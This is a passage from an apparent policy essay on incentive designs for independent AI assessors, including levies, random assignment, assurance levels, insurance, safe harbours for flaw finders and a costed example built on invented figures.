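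A developer can withhold access as well as money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which included the ability to run and repeat tests. Still, it suggests that an assessor with a guaranteed fee could lose the access it needs.

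The most useful rule in Kalkar and colleagues' paper lets an assessor report that the evidence is insufficient when a developer withholds something she needs, and it counts that as a valid result. A developer then can't pass by hiding things, and at worst the assessor is paid for a report of what she couldn't see.

### Stating how much an audit can promise

Two clean audit reports can look alike even when one rests on far better evidence. To address this, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The best audits had reached about this level when they wrote in January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second level requires more confidential information and covers the whole company.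 They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.

At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet reach this level or the third, and they propose research to make both feasible.

Audit levels could make it possible to reward diligence, although they provide no payment for finding failures. If insurers or government buyers required the second level, a careful auditor could charge more for reaching it. Someone would need to check auditors' claims, because a lenient auditor has an incentive to claim a higher level than she reached. The paper therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

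It also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to audited companies paying their auditors. Its many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain from compulsory audits.

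Insurance offers a more direct reward for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie recall that a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. An inspector who also insures the boiler must pay for the damage caused by any crack he misses. An AI assessor could likewise charge a higher fee and promise to pay a fixed sum if a serious flaw was found within a year. This would work for ordinary losses but not for a catastrophe, when the sum would be trivial compared with the damage and the assessor might be unable to pay it. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that a single AI failure could affect many customers at once, which makes the risk hard to insure.

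### Finders whom nobody hired

People outside AI companies find many of the flaws in their models. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and seven colleagues described the risks these researchers face, in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The terms of service of most leading AI models often forbade the kind of testing that reveals flaws. A company could sue researchers or close their accounts, and the fear of losing an account deterred anyone who needed it for other work. The rules mainly discouraged honest people, because criminals ignore such terms.

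Longpre and his colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established practice for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to suspend the researcher's account or limit its use. A researcher who broke the law or published recklessly would lose the protection. OpenAI widened its policy after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

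Both promises remove a penalty but don't reward researchers for finding failures. They are also voluntary, and when the post appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved the "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who has just exposed a company's failures may not trust that company to judge her motives. Longpre and his colleagues suggest that independent third parties handle the harder cases. Brundage and colleagues propose that lawmakers also provide safe harbours for auditors who follow best practice.

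Someone who finds a flaw also has to know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models may need a separate report to each company, and many people who find one post it on social media instead.

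A single form, developed in consultation with 49 experts, can send one report to several developers and public databases. A developer will find it harder to ignore a flaw if its competitors have received the same report. The form allows anonymity, which protects finders from retaliation. Anonymity also makes it harder to collect a bounty or build a reputation, so the finders who most need protection may be the hardest to reward.

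### One design, worked through

Suppose a law combined a levy, random assignment, a flat fee, spot checks, and a bonus for serious findings that a separate panel has confirmed.

| Part | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | A developer can't cut off the assessor's money | The developer still controls access |
| Random assignment | A developer can't shop for a lenient assessor | The draw may pick the wrong specialist |
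| Flat fee | The assessor can afford to do the work properly | She earns the same if she does it badly |
| Spot checks | Someone may discover skipped or invented work | Flaws that are hard for everyone to find |
| Bonus for confirmed serious findings | The assessor has a reason to keep searching | A temptation to exaggerate |

In this invented example, as in the earlier one, one model in five has a serious flaw, which a careless assessor finds 30% of the time and a diligent one 90%. Diligence now costs an extra $300,000 per assessment for specialists and computing power. It raises the chance of finding a flaw by 12 percentage points, so to cover that cost, the bonus must be worth at least $2.5 million (300,000 / 0.12) to an assessor who loses nothing by reporting.

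| Arrangement | Bonus needed | Average bonus paid per assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays, and an adverse report costs the assessor $2 million in future business | $4.5 million | $810,000 |
| Levy and random assignment | $2.5 million | $450,000 |
| The same, and the assessor forfeits a $1 million fee if a spot check reveals a flaw she missed | $2.32 million | $418,000 |
| Levy, random assignment and one planted flaw in every model | $417,000 | $450,000 |

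Random assignment saves the most, because the bonus no longer has to make up for lost business. Spot checks save little, because they expose few of the missed flaws. If a second team repeats one assessment in five and finds 90% of the flaws, it will expose a missed flaw only 18% of the time. For a penalty to replace the bonus entirely, the assessor would have to forfeit about $14 million for each exposed miss, which few could pay. In Gujarat a college could repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon, but repeating a search of an AI model costs about as much as the first search. Spot checks of AI assessments are more useful for catching assessors who skipped the work and for estimating how many flaws remain.

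Planting flaws leaves the average payout unchanged but makes an assessor's income much more predictable. Instead of winning $2.5 million in fewer than one assessment in five, a diligent assessor would earn about $450,000 in a typical one, which a small nonprofit can plan around. However, the developer's own staff will probably be the ones who train the planted flaw into a copy of the model. They would then know what it is and could tell an assessor they liked.

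With 20 assessments a year, the fund would spend $20 million on flat fees ($1 million each), $4 million on spot checks and about $9 million on bonuses, plus the cost of the panel. Four developers paying Koivula and Tlaie's lowest figure of $10 million would contribute $40 million. Companies of this size could afford the scheme even if the invented figures are too low by half.

The panel should work for a flat fee and use definitions of "serious" that the fund published before the search began. Developers could also list the flaws they already know about, in enough detail to reproduce them, and the assessor would earn nothing for finding those. A candid developer would then face fewer embarrassing discoveries, and the fund would save money.

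California's designation criteria and Kalkar and colleagues' proposal both conflict with the bonus. A fund could respect them by paying its official assessor a flat fee and offering a bounty to anyone else who later finds a serious flaw that she missed. Each successful claim would count against the assessor when the fund next assigned work. Bounty hunters would need a legal safe harbour and would miss flaws that can be found only with inside access, but no assessor's pay would depend on her own conclusions.

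### Scarce assessors and wary developers

There may not be enough qualified evaluators to do all this. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small and closely connected to the AI companies' own staff. If only three organisations can test a model's knowledge of biology, and one has a conflict of interest, only two are left for random assignment.

The number of people needed isn't enormous, though. Leading developers each release a new model about every two months, so five of them would produce 30 a year. If each model needed four teams of four specialists for 20 working days, that would take 9,600 days of work a year, or about 44 people working full time. Finding that many people is possible, but it's harder to find ones who have the rare skills, can keep secrets and would turn down an AI company's salary. The fund could draw lots within each speciality and let small groups bid together.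 Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside grants for training and new entrants.

Sharing the work among more assessors also exposes each developer's secrets to more outsiders. An AI company that has spent months vetting one evaluator won't welcome an unfamiliar one chosen at random. The designation body could vet each assessor once on behalf of all developers, and assessors could read the most sensitive documents only in controlled rooms or on controlled machines. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report only to the developer, the designation body, and any regulator or court that has to act on it, while the public would get a short statement of what the assessor tested and the overall result. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but can't eliminate it, and a leak of one company's training methods could lead the others to stop cooperating.

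Licensing can also do harm. Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks paid rating agencies that the government had designated, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. The designation made lenient ratings more valuable, because investors relied on them. A Californian developer will likewise be able to pick any designated organisation, and the state's approval may make them all look equally good. Firms licensed early could also help write standards that suit them. California's agency must consult auditors and include engineers from AI companies in its working groups. It needs their knowledge, but both groups would find an undemanding standard convenient. Licensing does less harm when a fund assigns the evaluators, because firms then can't win customers by being lenient.

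Finally, a developer may treat an assessor who earns a bonus for finding failures as an adversary. Staff who would have mentioned a worry informally may answer only written questions, with a lawyer copied in. The assessor could then miss more problems than the bonus helps it find, particularly problems in a company's decision-making, which outsiders learn about mostly by talking to people. The bonus could be limited to attacks on the model, where cooperation matters less, and a separate team on a flat fee could interview staff. Where assessment is voluntary, as in California, a wary developer can decline it.
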